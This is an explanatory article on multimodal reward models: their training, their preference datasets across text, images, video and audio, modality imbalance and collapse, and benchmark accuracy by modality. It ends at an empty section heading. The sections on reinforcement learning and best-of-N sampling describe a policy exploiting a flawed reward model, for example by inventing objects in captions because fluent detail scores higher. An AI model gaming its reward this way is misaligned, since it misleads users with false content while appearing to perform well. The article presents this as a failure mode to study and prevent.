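# Reward models for text, images and audio: modality imbalance and modality collapse

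## What does a multimodal reward model do, and how is it trained?

A reward model is a neural network that predicts which of two or more outputs people would prefer. Developers train one because a good answer is hard to define by rule, but most people can read two answers and pick the better one. The network learns from many such choices and can then score far more outputs than human judges could. Training an AI model to produce outputs that score highly is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it became standard with chatbots that handled only text. Current models also take in or produce images, audio and video. Each of these kinds of data is called a modality, and a model that handles text, vision and audio together is called omni-modal.

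Suppose a photo shows a woman reading on a park bench, and it has two possible captions. The first is "A woman reads on a bench." The second is "A woman loses herself in a novel on a quiet park bench while her dog dozes at her feet." The photo contains no dog, so people who check it choose the first caption. A reward model may well give the second a higher score because it is longer and better written. Most research on multimodal reward models concerns this mistake in some way.

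### How images and sound become tokens

Developers usually build a multimodal reward model by retraining an ordinary multimodal model to judge. Its core is a language model, which converts each token (a short piece of text) into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. To use a photo or a recording, the system must first turn it into vectors of the same length. *OmniSIFT* (2026) describes the typical design as an encoder for each modality, a projector after each encoder, and the language model at the end. The encoder turns raw pixels or sound into vectors that summarise their content. The projector, a much smaller network, converts those vectors to the length the language model expects. In *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), for example, the audio projector consists of two linear layers with a simple nonlinear function between them. The language model then processes one long sequence of vectors,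 some from words and others from patches of an image or slices of sound.

The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a current system that converts sound into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy each pitch carries, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. The audio encoder compresses these columns sixteenfold, so each token covers about 160 milliseconds and a ten-second clip becomes about 63 tokens. Video frames go through a separate vision encoder. The system interleaves the two streams and inserts timestamps as text so that the language model can tell which sound belongs to which frame. The language model produces text, which a second model turns into speech.

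Designs vary in how much the modalities share. *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) runs images and audio through one encoder and keeps only the input layers and projectors separate. *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes how early systems attached a ready-made vision encoder to a language model whose weights were frozen (not changed by training), while later ones train the parts together.

### Judging text about an image, and judging an image

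A multimodal reward model may do either of two jobs. In visual understanding, the prompt contains an image or video with a question, and the reward model compares two written answers. In visual generation, the prompt is a written description, and the reward model compares two images or videos that other models made from it. Wang and colleagues train one reward model for both. The benchmark in *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) extends this division to nine tasks. In four, the output is a text answer to a prompt that is either plain text or includes an image, a video or an audio clip. In another four, the output is a generated image, video, sound or three-dimensional object. The ninth task is editing an existing image.

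Reward models can make different mistakes in understanding and generation. Ranking captions for the park bench photo is an understanding task. Both candidates are text, so a network that ignored the photo entirely could still rank them by their prose. In generation, the candidates are themselves images or sounds, so a network that ignored them would have nothing to compare. However, a network can still reward an attractive picture that does not match the description. Generated video with a soundtrack is even harder to judge, because the picture and sound may each be good but not fit together. *VA-Judger* (2026) trains a single reward model on human preferences for such clips, covering picture quality, sound quality, fidelity to the prompt, and how well the picture and sound match.

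### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

The training data consist of preference pairs. Each pair contains two responses to the same prompt and a label that marks the better one. The labels come from human annotators or another AI model. Researchers call the better response "chosen" and the other "rejected". For images, *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) represents a pair as an image, a query, two answers and the label. In the park example, the query is "Describe this photo", the plain caption is chosen, and the caption with the dog is rejected.

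To build the reward model, Li and colleagues take a vision-language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a reward head, a small layer that converts the network's final internal state into a single number. The model scores the two answers separately, processing each one together with the image and the query. Jin and colleagues trained only the language model and the head during this stage and kept the vision and audio encoders frozen. As a result, if the vision encoder loses some detail of a photo, preference training cannot recover it.

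What the training needs is a formula that turns two scores into a penalty. The standard one comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The model assigns every item a positive strength, and the probability that a judge prefers one item to another is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength of a response is *e* raised to the power of its score, the probability depends only on the difference *d* between the scores:

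*d* = score of chosen − score of rejected

P(chosen preferred) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*))

loss = −ln P

If the reward model gives the plain caption 2.0 and the caption with the dog 0.5, the difference is 1.5. Since *e*^(−1.5) is about 0.22, the model assigns the human choice a probability *P* of 1/1.22, or about 0.82, and the loss is −ln 0.82, about 0.20. If the scores were swapped, so that the caption with the invented dog scored higher, *P* would fall to 0.18 and the loss would rise to 1.70. Equal scores would give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over all pairs. Each pair pushes its two scores apart with a strength proportional to 1 − *P*, which is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore have little further effect on the weights.

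Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predicted preference, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 still give a probability of 0.82. Because the loss only compares responses to the same prompt, it does not ensure that a 2.0 for a caption means the same as a 2.0 for an answer about a recording. Both captions also share the same photo, so anything the photo alone adds to their scores cancels in the subtraction. The photo can lower the loss only through how well each caption fits it. If the wording alone separates chosen from rejected captions across the training data, the loss can fall nearly to zero without the model using the photo.

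Researchers usually report a reward model's accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. Guessing earns 50%.

Scalar reward models, which some papers call discriminative, output a number from a reward head. A generative reward model keeps the word-predicting layer and writes its verdict as text. In the version Wang and colleagues describe, the model receives instructions, the prompt and both responses, and training raises the probability that it names the response people preferred. Many generative models write out their reasons before giving a verdict. Reinforcement learning can train these models by giving one point for a verdict that matches the human label and another for output in the required format. In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) also describe a hybrid that writes a critique of a response and passes it to a reward head, which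 produces the score. They regard scalar models as fast but opaque, and generative ones as easier to interpret but in need of much more computation.

### What the scores are for

Reward models are mainly used in reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, generates a response to a prompt. The reward model scores the response, and an optimisation algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. This cycle repeats over a large set of prompts. The algorithm also subtracts a penalty from the score, which grows as the policy's word probabilities move away from those of a frozen copy made before this stage. Without the penalty, the policy could learn to produce strange text that happens to score well.

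The penalty limits drift, but it does not correct the reward model. If captions with invented pets score higher than plain ones, the policy will learn to invent pets, and its reward will rise as it does. Li and colleagues give this problem as a reason to care about how a reward model behaves on unfamiliar data, since a policy in training keeps producing responses unlike those in the preference dataset.

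Best-of-N sampling needs no further training. The policy writes N responses, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. This can improve answers considerably if the reward model is sound. If it is flawed, a larger N also makes it more likely that some response will exploit the flaw. A single caption may never mention the dog, but at least one of thirty probably will, and the system will return it because the flawed reward model scores it highest. Rejection sampling, a related method, fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring responses instead of returning them.

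Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. The policy in effect becomes its own reward model, so it can learn misleading patterns directly from the pairs.

### Three meanings of "modality imbalance"

Papers on these systems use the phrase "modality imbalance" for three different problems, often without a warning that others mean something else by it.

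Jin and colleagues use "modality imbalance" to mean uneven coverage. Most reward models, they write, concentrate on text and images and offer little support for video or audio. This kind of imbalance includes both the uneven data and the uneven judgment that results from it. Their own training set is also imbalanced. Fewer than 12,000 of its roughly 317,000 pairs concern video, and its list of component datasets has none for audio tasks.

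In an older sense, modality imbalance means that a network learns from different modalities at different speeds. Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019), in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, trained networks to recognise human actions in video clips. A network that used only the picture reached 72.6% accuracy, while one that used both picture and sound reached 71.4%, even though the larger network could in principle match the smaller one by giving the sound zero weight. They attribute this partly to modalities that "overfit and generalize at different rates", so a single training schedule cannot suit them all. *Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion* (2026) uses the same meaning and describes training as tending to favour whichever modality converges fastest. This kind of imbalance can arise even when every example contains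 both modalities in full.

In the remaining sense, modality imbalance concerns what a finished model relies on when it answers. Aniri, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD-V*, define it as disproportionate reliance on the text at the expense of the rest of the input. They study models that answer questions about images, not reward models, and measure the imbalance by dividing a model's attention to image tokens by its attention to text tokens. The ratio rose when they magnified the relevant part of the picture and fell when they blacked out a patch of it. This measure is convenient but indirect, because attention shows where a network draws information from but doesn't prove that changing the image would change the answer. For reward models, the closest equivalent is what Li and colleagues call a text-only shortcut, a pattern in the wording that predicts the label in one dataset but fails elsewhere.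 The simplest candidate is length. In RLHF-V, one of the datasets they examined, the chosen response is the longer one in 67.8% of pairs, so a reward model that learned to prefer longer responses would favour the caption with the dog regardless of the photo.

The three problems can occur separately. A reward model trained on little audio may use the recording every time but judge it badly. One trained on a million photos may still rank captions by their style. The caption about the dog could win because the model was trained on too few photos, because it learned to recognize good prose before it learned to match words to pictures, or because the finished model gives the photo too little weight. The error looks the same in each case, but more photos would be a natural remedy only for the first.

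Terms for uneven reliance on modalities are used loosely. *Information Router for Mitigating Modality Dominance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists "modality dominance", "modality collapse" and "greedy" learning as names that different authors give to the same bias. It is more useful to treat the first two as degrees. Modality dominance is reliance on one modality when another holds information needed for the right judgment. Modality collapse is the extreme case, in which a modality that is present has almost no effect on the output. *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (Chaudhuri, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) describes collapse in similar terms, as a tendency to rely on a subset of the modalities and ignore the rest. In models built around a language model, the modality still used after collapse is usually text, according to *MiMIC* (2026), which also distinguishes collapse,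 where the model fails to use an image it has been given, from a missing input.

Changing the photo while keeping the captions distinguishes dominance from collapse. Suppose the caption that mentions a dog leads by 1.5 points when the photo has no dog, and the photo is then replaced with one in which a dog lies at the woman's feet. If the lead grows to 2.5, this is dominance, because the photo influences the scores in the right direction but too little to overturn the preference for fluent prose in the first case. If the lead stays at 1.5, the photo has no effect on the verdict, and the modality has collapsed. The test has to compare the gap between the two scores, because a new photo might raise or lower both together without affecting which caption wins.

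Two similar terms can cause confusion. "Cross-modal alignment" can mean matching embeddings, the vectors that encoders produce for a text and for a sound or image. For example, *OmniNFT* (2026) rewards generated audio for its similarity to the prompt, as measured by an audio-text encoder called CLAP. Modality collapse is unrelated to "mode collapse", in which a generative model produces only a few kinds of output however varied its training data are.

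## Where do multimodal preference data come from?

Developers make preference pairs in different ways, and the method determines how the chosen response differs from the rejected one. If someone corrects a single false statement in an answer, the two versions differ in little else. If two unrelated models each write an answer, the pair may differ in length, tone, detail and accuracy, and the label doesn't indicate which of these differences mattered.

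### Corrected answers and planted errors

In RLHF-V, a dataset for image understanding, human annotators read a model's answer about an image and rewrite the parts that are wrong. The corrected answer becomes the chosen response and the original becomes the rejected one. An annotator given the caption about the dog would delete only the dog. Such a pair is very informative because the two captions differ mainly in the false detail. The method is slow, since a person has to check every claim against the photo. It also leaves some stray patterns in the text. For example, RLHF-V's chosen answers tend to be longer.

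POVID reverses the procedure by starting from a correct answer and using an AI model to add plausible mistakes, such as an absent object that often appears in similar scenes. The original answer is labeled as chosen and the altered one as rejected, so nobody has to compare them. However, the added mistakes may differ from the ones a policy makes during training, and the edits may leave cues in the wording that let a reward model identify the chosen answer without using the image.

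*Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* (Broukhim, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes several similar methods for audio. ReaLchords pairs a melody with its original chords and with random ones, and labels the random version as worse. Emo-DPO labels speech with the requested emotion as better than neutral speech. SpeechAlign treats real recordings as always better than synthetic speech. No listener compared the clips, so these labels are assumptions. A reward model trained on SpeechAlign's pairs could do well by detecting synthesis artefacts, which would help little in choosing between two synthetic clips.

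### AI models as judges

VLFeedback replaces human annotators with a stronger model. Several vision-language models answer the same question about an image, GPT-4V rates the answers, and two answers with different ratings form a preference pair. This is much cheaper than human labelling, but the reward model learns GPT-4V's preferences, including its mistakes.

*Omni-RRM* (Kong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) added checks to this approach and extended it to video and audio. Its dataset, Omni-Preference, contains about 41,000 pairs. To create a pair, Kong and colleagues give the same question to a strong model and a weak one, for example the 7-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL. They use the gap in ability only to get answers of different quality. Two other models, GPT-4o-mini and Doubao-1.5-Pro, act as "teachers" and label the pairs. Each teacher scores both answers from 0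 to 10, chooses the better one, and explains its choice in terms of fluency, relevance, accuracy, reasoning and safety. Kong and colleagues discard the pair if the teachers choose different winners or either one declares a tie.

The precaution mattered most for audio. The teachers preferred the weak model's answer 2% to 17% of the time for images and 18% to 32% of the time for audio, depending on the teacher and the two models. Filtering also removed 21% to 29% of the audio pairs, compared with 10% to 17% of the image pairs and 19% of the video pairs. Perhaps the strong and weak audio models were closer in ability, or perhaps the teachers were worse at judging answers about sound, but we can't tell which from these rates alone.

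Four people with graduate-level experience then checked 300 of the remaining pairs, 100 for each modality. Their majority choice matched the dataset's label for 82% of both the image and video pairs and 85% of the audio pairs. The audio figure is reassuring about the pairs that were kept, but it doesn't show that audio is easy to label. Filtering had already removed more than a fifth of the audio candidates, and those the teachers disagreed on were probably the hardest.

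*Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026) applies the same idea to synthetic speech. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS produces one reading of a text, and a smaller student model produces ten. Speech recognition filters out readings with the wrong words. The proposed label always favours the Gemini TTS reading, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether that reading's delivery suits the text better.

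There is some reason to doubt this judge. Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues (2026), in *GSRM*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro five example clips with human ratings and asked it to rate how natural other synthetic dialogues sounded. Its ratings correlated with those of human listeners at −0.05 on one dataset and 0.14 on another, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Rating a single clip is harder than choosing between clips from two different systems, so the labels for the speech pairs may be considerably more accurate than these ratings. Still, an AI judge that works well on images may not be reliable for sound.

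### People comparing generated outputs

Human comparisons are most plentiful for generated images. A person can compare two pictures at a glance but has to listen to two songs one after the other. In *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025) convert human judgments of images into pairs. The Human Preference Dataset holds about 700,000 votes on images that different models made from the same description, and the image with more votes becomes the chosen image in the pair. In EvalMuse, at least three people score each image from 1 to 5. For each prompt, Wang and colleagues pair the images with the highest and lowest average scores and ignore the rest.

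The *Step-Audio-EditX Technical Report* (2025), on a model that generates and edits speech, describes an even stricter rule for selecting preference pairs. Annotators rate 20 responses to each prompt on a 5-point scale, and the two responses in a pair must differ by more than 3 points. If the ratings are whole numbers, only a 5 paired with a 1 qualifies. Wide gaps make the labels more reliable, but they leave the reward model with few training pairs of similar quality. In best-of-N sampling, most comparisons are between responses of similar quality, because all the candidates come from the same policy.

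For music, Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *CMI-RewardBench*, had 31 annotators compare pieces from 23 generation systems. For each pair, the annotators made one choice for musical quality and another for how well the piece followed its prompt, which could include lyrics or a reference recording. The resulting dataset, CMI-Pref, contains 4,027 pairs and 133.8 hours of music, or about two minutes per pair. Ma and colleagues also used an AI model, Qwen3-Omni, to label a set of 130,000 pairs, and kept 110,000 after checking the labels for consistency.

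VoiceJudge, a reward model described in *M5-TTS* (2026), was trained on the largest human-labelled speech collection among these projects, about 100,000 pairs. Its developers plan to release the model's weights and the code to run it, which would let others use the model but not study or rebalance its training pairs.

Speech pairs have an advantage over pairs of captions because both clips can contain the same words. *UniSRM* (2026) generates both clips from the same text with different synthesis models, and people verify the data. A reward model trained on these pairs has to use the sound because it can't learn to pick the winner from the transcript.

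### How much data each modality has

Large training sets usually combine existing datasets, so they inherit any imbalance in them. Omni-RewardData, the training set that Jin and colleagues assembled, contains about 248,000 general pairs and 69,000 instruction-tuning pairs. A general pair records which response is better overall. An instruction-tuning pair adds a written criterion and records which response better meets it. For instance, a caption that is worse overall could win if the criterion asked only for vivid writing. GPT-4o wrote the criteria and labels, and three smaller models checked them.

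Answers about images make up just over half of Omni-RewardData, with 161,302 pairs. Another 74,277 pairs concern plain text, 70,008 concern generated images, and 11,795 compare generated videos, none of which are instruction-tuning pairs. The dataset has no pairs for answers about video or for audio. Jin and colleagues' benchmark nevertheless includes two audio tasks, so any ability their reward model has on them must come from the underlying model or carry over from text and vision.

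A dataset's reported size can also overstate how many preference pairs it contains. Wang and colleagues report about 236,000 training samples, but only about 88,000 are pairs. The rest are scores for single outputs, and 34,000 of those scores are for the individual answers in 17,000 video pairs already counted in the total. The table below counts only pairs.

| Dataset | Text | Images | Video | Audio | Who chose the labels |
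|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Omni-RewardData (Jin and colleagues) | 74,277 | 231,310 | 11,795 | 0 | People and AI models |
| UnifiedReward data (Wang and colleagues) | 0 | 61,000 | 27,000 | 0 | Mixed sources |
| Omni-Preference (Kong and colleagues) | 0 | 17,000 | 12,200 | 11,800 | AI models |
| CMI-Pref (Ma and colleagues) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4,027 (music) | People |
| CMI-Pref-Pseudo (Ma and colleagues) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 110,000 (music) | AI model |
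| VoiceJudge data (*M5-TTS*) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100,000 (speech) | People |

The two general-purpose collections at the top of the table contain no audio. Further down are two large audio entries, but an AI model labelled one and the other belongs to an internal project. Both cover generated sound. The only pairs in the table that cover answers to questions about a sound are the 11,800 in Omni-Preference, and people did not choose their labels.

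There has long been little research on audio preferences. Broukhim and colleagues screened about 500 papers and found only 30 that applied preference learning to audio, half of them on recognising emotions. They found six datasets in which people directly compared audio clips, four of them public. They searched in March 2025, before most of the speech and music projects described here.

### Real recordings with human labels

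In audio generation, the responses are synthetic by definition, so real recordings can appear only as prompts or as a standard of comparison. In audio understanding, however, a reward model has to handle the noise and variety of voices in real recordings. Human preference data for such recordings are especially rare.

*Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences* (2025) uses clips from AudioCaps and Clotho, collections of everyday sounds taken from YouTube and the sound-sharing site Freesound. Four annotators judged pairs of captions for each clip, and the researchers kept only unanimous verdicts, 1,473 from AudioCaps and 1,555 from Clotho. They collected another 4,424 human preferences themselves, for a total of roughly 7,450. They also added artificial pairs in which the rejected caption describes an unrelated clip. These pairs train the reward model to detect gross mismatches but not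 subtle ones, such as mistaking a van for a bus.

Other projects meet only part of the requirement. Omni-Preference takes its audio questions from Clotho-AQA, which uses real recordings, but gets its labels from AI models. Step-Audio-EditX starts from audio that real users supplied and has human ratings, but its responses are generated. Shen and colleagues gathered 31,000 expert ratings of conversations, but the conversations all use synthetic speech and the ratings are scores rather than direct comparisons. *Multi-Dimensional Prosody Judgment For Live Streaming Speech Synthesis*, a 2026 paper on voices for online sales broadcasts, compares human recordings with synthetic speech in 200 of its 1,043 main test pairs. The audio is not redistributed because of licensing.

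Preference data for testing are also scarce. Kong and colleagues tested their reward model on audio by converting written prompts from an existing text dataset to synthetic speech and keeping the original human labels. They acknowledge that this leaves out recording noise and natural variation between speakers, and report that they found no suitable benchmark of preferences about real audio. People also assigned the labels before the prompts were converted to speech, so the labels can't reflect how the speech sounds.

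### Align-anything-200k

Align-anything-200k is an attempt to cover every modality under one annotation scheme. In *Align Anything*, Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2024) took prompts from 24 multimodal datasets, revised them with AI models, and collected responses from 27 models. The dataset has about 200,000 annotated examples in eight subtasks. Seven of the subtasks also appear in the benchmark by Jin and colleagues. In the eighth, both the prompt and the response combine text and images.

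Annotators judge each response on several dimensions, three of which apply to every subtask. Prompt adherence measures whether the response contains what the prompt requested. Rule conformity concerns logic and physics, so a video of water flowing uphill would lose points unless the prompt called for it. Information richness measures how thorough and detailed the response is. The caption about the dog could score higher on richness, although its invented content should lower its score on other dimensions.

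The other dimensions depend on the subtask. Annotators score text answers for clarity, and generated images, videos and sounds for aesthetics, which for sound means audio without noise or distortion. Video has three more dimensions: temporal consistency (no sudden jumps between frames), content coherence (whether the parts fit together) and motion naturalness. Generated sound is also scored for audio consistency, which covers smooth transitions and steady tone and rhythm. When a response combines text and images, annotators also judge whether the two match.

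Each response receives a score from 0 to 3 on each dimension, with a written reason. It also receives what Ji and colleagues call language feedback, which consists of a critique describing its strengths and weaknesses and a refinement suggesting improvements. For the caption about the dog, the critique might point out that the photo contains no dog, and the refinement might suggest removing the dog from the caption. A preference label alone would record only which caption lost. Ji and colleagues also use this feedback to train policies.

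People and AI models annotated the resulting dataset together, although it is called a human preference dataset. GPT-4o helped with text and images, and Gemini 1.5 Pro helped with video and audio.

*REAL* (2026) describes a similar but more precise kind of written feedback for speech. This feedback links each observation to a particular stretch of audio, then to the quality it affects and the overall verdict. For example, a comment about an odd pause would point to where the pause occurs.

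### How often annotators agree

To test their labels, Ji and colleagues sampled 100 pairs from each subtask and had 10 annotators compare the responses, with and without language feedback.

| Subtask | Agreement without feedback | Agreement with feedback |
|---|---:|---:|
| Text answer to text | 73.2% | 74.1% |
| Text answer about an image | 62.5% | 70.5% |
| Text answer about a video | 62.1% | 67.2% |
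| Text answer about a sound | 61.8% | 68.6% |
| Image from text | 63.2% | 69.2% |
| Video from text | 60.8% | 65.8% |
| Sound from text | 58.7% | 64.3% |
| Text and image from text and image | 62.7% | 68.3% |

Agreement is lowest for generated sound, but the largest drop is between text-only tasks and multimodal ones. Agreement on the seven multimodal subtasks is within a 4.5-point range, and the reported margins on them are 4.6 to 7.7 points. The study therefore gives good evidence that multimodal preferences are less consistent than preferences about text, but only weak evidence that preferences about audio are less consistent than those about images or video.

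Language feedback raised agreement by 5 to 8 points in the multimodal subtasks and by less than 1 point for text. Perhaps annotators looked and listened more carefully because they had to explain their reasons. But if they all read the same critique, the critique could also have steered them towards the same answer, whether or not it was correct.

The paper is inconsistent about what these percentages measure. The main text presents them as agreement in human preferences, but the appendix describes a study of the same size that compares AI preferences with human ones. If the percentages measure agreement between AI and humans, then AI labels for generated sound match human choices less than 60% of the time, and a reward model trained on those labels would learn many of the errors.

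### What agreement implies for accuracy

If the percentages do measure agreement between people, they limit how accurate a reward model can appear. Suppose two annotators judge a pair independently, and each picks the more popular response with probability *q*. They agree if both pick it or if neither does, so the agreement rate *A* is:

*A* = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²

Solving for *q* gives:

*q* = (1 + √(2*A* − 1)) / 2

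An agreement of 73.2% for text gives a *q* of about 84%, and an agreement of 58.7% for generated sound gives about 71%. A reward model that always picked the more popular response would match one annotator's label with probability *q*, and no model could do better on average. With language feedback, the limits would be about 85% for text and 77% for generated sound.

This calculation assumes that annotators disagree equally often on every pair. At the other extreme, they might be unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on the rest. The best possible accuracy would then equal the agreement rate, 73% for text and 59% for generated sound. Real data should fall between these extremes. An accuracy of 65% would therefore leave clear room for improvement on text, but could be close to the limit on generated sound.

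Testers can raise the limit by collecting more labels for each pair. With a *q* of 71%, the majority of three annotators would favour the more popular response about 79% of the time. *DRAMA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for generated speech, shows this effect with an automated judge. Across the benchmark's six dimensions, the judge agreed with individual annotators 65% to 73% of the time and with the consensus 66% to 82% of the time. Part of this gain comes from leaving out cases with no consensus, which are presumably the hardest.

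Agreement also varies within a modality, depending on which pairs annotators see and what they have to decide. Broukhim and colleagues cite 60% agreement for an earlier music dataset and 75% for text summaries. But when three annotators relabelled the 500 test pairs in CMI-Pref, they matched the original labels about 75% of the time. In the check of Omni-Preference, agreement among the four annotators reached 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, probably in part because the teachers had already removed many of the doubtful pairs.

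Disagreement does less harm in training than in testing. If annotators choose the better response 71% of the time and their errors are random, training on enough pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss still gives that response the higher score. But systematic errors don't average out. If an AI judge consistently prefers fluent descriptions of sounds that aren't in the recording, training on another 100,000 of its labels will only reinforce that preference in the reward model.

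## How accurately do reward models judge each modality?

Reward models judge text best and generated sound worst. The broadest comparison tested models mostly from 2024 and early 2025. On average, they picked the better text answer 78% of the time and the better sound clip 53% of the time, barely above guessing. Their accuracy on images and video fell in between. This order is probably right, but the size of the gaps is uncertain because researchers choose and filter the test pairs differently for each modality.

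Most of the judges in these comparisons are general-purpose multimodal models that researchers prompt to choose between two responses. They work as generative reward models without training on preference pairs.

### Nine tasks in one benchmark

Two benchmarks share the name Omni-RewardBench. The one by Jin and colleagues has 3,725 pairs across the nine tasks described earlier. Three doctoral students in computer science wrote the criteria and independently labelled every pair. The team discarded 23% of the examples because the criterion was invalid, and then another 15% because the annotators' preferences conflicted.

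| Task | All judges that accept the task | Six judges that accept sound | All judges, ties included |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Text answer to text | 78.4% | 82.3% | 67.3% |
| Text answer about an image | 68.6% | 69.2% | 55.5% |
| Text answer about a video | 73.8% | 75.8% | 63.0% |
| Text answer about a sound | 66.4% | 66.4% | 59.7% |
| Image from text | 64.6% | 63.6% | 55.3% |
| Video from text | 66.6% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
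| Sound from text | 52.6% | 52.6% | 34.8% |
| 3D object from text | 63.5% | 63.6% | 54.0% |
| Edited image | 58.1% | 61.9% | 48.6% |

The left-hand column averages 35 judges, except in the two sound rows, where it averages the only six that could judge sound. The 35 include PickScore and HPSv2, which were built to score generated images and do no better than chance on text. The middle column is a fairer comparison because it averages the same six judges in every row, although Jin and colleagues used a separate audio version of GPT-4o for the sound tasks. These six score 16 points lower on questions about sound than on text, and 30 points lower on generated sound than on text. They score only 3 points lower on questions about sound than on questions about images, so their exceptional weakness is in judging generated sound.

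Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 60.9% on that task and Gemini 1.5 Flash only 40.7%. The other four scored between 50.8% and 55.1%, close to what guessing would give on roughly 400 pairs.

Disagreement between annotators limits the accuracy a judge can reach, but it can't fully explain this. Jin and colleagues had already removed conflicting labels, and their scalar reward model scored 66.4%, up from 54.8% for its base model, even though its preference data contain no audio. The labels therefore contain a pattern that a model can learn.

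The choice of pairs may explain some of the lower accuracy on sound. The text answers came from 13 models and the images from 27, but every sound clip came from a single generator, Tango. Two outputs from the same generator tend to be alike, which makes them harder to rank. Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for images in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*. Their best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, agreed with people on 79.7% of pairs from different generators and 70.4% of pairs from the same one. But the 3D objects in Jin and colleagues' benchmark also came from a single generator, and the same six judges scored 11 points higher on those than on the sound clips.

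The right-hand column adds the pairs that people labelled as ties. A judge then has three options, so random guessing scores 33%. Generative judges can answer "tie", but a scalar reward model almost never gives two responses exactly the same score. Jin and colleagues therefore count a small enough difference as a tie. They set the threshold to whatever gives the highest accuracy on the test itself, which favours scalar models.

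For generated sound, the reported percentages are consistent with 411 pairs, of which only 15 were ties. The drop in accuracy from 52.6% to 34.8% must therefore come mainly from judges that declared a tie when people heard a difference. Jin and colleagues' scalar model scored 64.0%, with almost no drop, apparently because its best threshold produced no ties.

### Speech and music

Kong and colleagues report 66.8% accuracy on audio for Omni-RRM, their 7-billion-parameter reward model. On the same test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, scored 66.5%, and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the base model for Omni-RRM, scored 62.4%. These scores measure something different from the 66.4% average for questions about sound in the table above.

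The test is Audio-HH-RLHF, the set of synthetic spoken prompts mentioned in the previous section. It is based on HH-RLHF, a text dataset that records which of two chatbot replies people found more helpful or less harmful. If someone asks how to get wine out of a carpet, the better reply is the same whether the question is typed or spoken. A judge that transcribes the speech correctly has all the information it needs, so the benchmark mainly tests speech recognition and the ability to judge text. A judge could do well on it without being able to distinguish non-speech sounds, such as rain and applause. Comparing each judge's score with its score on the written prompts would show how much accuracy falls when the prompts are spoken.

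Kong and colleagues' figure of 80.2% for video isn't directly comparable either. For that test, they selected pairs of answers with very different ratings, and such pairs are easier to rank. The 13-point gap between video and audio may be due as much to this selection as to the modality.

Music offers a better test of listening, because the responses are audio. CMI-RewardBench, by Ma and colleagues, combines four collections. Two contain single clips that people rated, 500 from PAM and 413 from MusicEval, and judges are measured by how well their scores correlate with those ratings. The third has 1,340 pairs from Music Arena, a website where users compare generated tracks. The fourth is the 500-pair test set of CMI-Pref, divided equally among four kinds of prompt: a description alone, a description with lyrics, a description with a reference recording, and all three. The table gives accuracy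 on the pairs. "Musicality" means how good the piece sounds, and "alignment" means how well it follows the prompt.

| Judge | Musicality, CMI-Pref | Musicality, Music Arena | Alignment, no reference recording | Alignment, with reference recording |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CMI-RM (2026) | 78.2% | 73.4% | 70.2% | 77.8% |
| SongEval-RM (2025) | 72.4% | 73.9% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 70.0% | 69.8% | 67.2% | 72.8% |
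| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 65.8% | 68.9% | 64.0% | 66.8% |
| Jin and colleagues' reward model (2025) | 65.6% | 54.0% | 66.8% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni (2025) | 60.4% | 59.6% | 63.6% | 64.0% |

CMI-RM is Ma and colleagues' own reward model, a small network of about 30 million trainable parameters on top of frozen music and text encoders. Its 78.2% accuracy is close to the best possible. Annotators agreed with each other 75% of the time on these test pairs, so by the formula in the previous section, the highest accuracy any judge could reach is between about 75% and 85%.

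But CMI-RM trained on other pairs from CMI-Pref, so it could have learned the tastes of that dataset's annotators. On Music Arena, which neither model trained on, SongEval-RM did just as well as CMI-RM. A music version of CLAP, a much simpler method that only measures how similar a clip is to its description, also matched CMI-RM on alignment without a reference recording, scoring 70.4%.

Jin and colleagues' reward model did much better than guessing on short generated sounds, but only slightly better than guessing on Music Arena. Any ability it carried over from text and vision doesn't extend reliably to music.

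Gemini 3 Pro is less accurate than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro in all four columns, though the differences are small and some may be due to chance. The newer model does better on the rated clips, where its musicality scores correlate with listeners' ratings at 0.60 on PAM, compared with 0.45 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It clearly improved at judging images, but its progress on music was mixed at best.

Accuracy far below 50% usually results from something other than poor judgment of quality. For example, Qwen2-Audio scored 8.6% on CMI-Pref musicality because it often failed to give its answer in the required format.

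### Images, and text mixed with images

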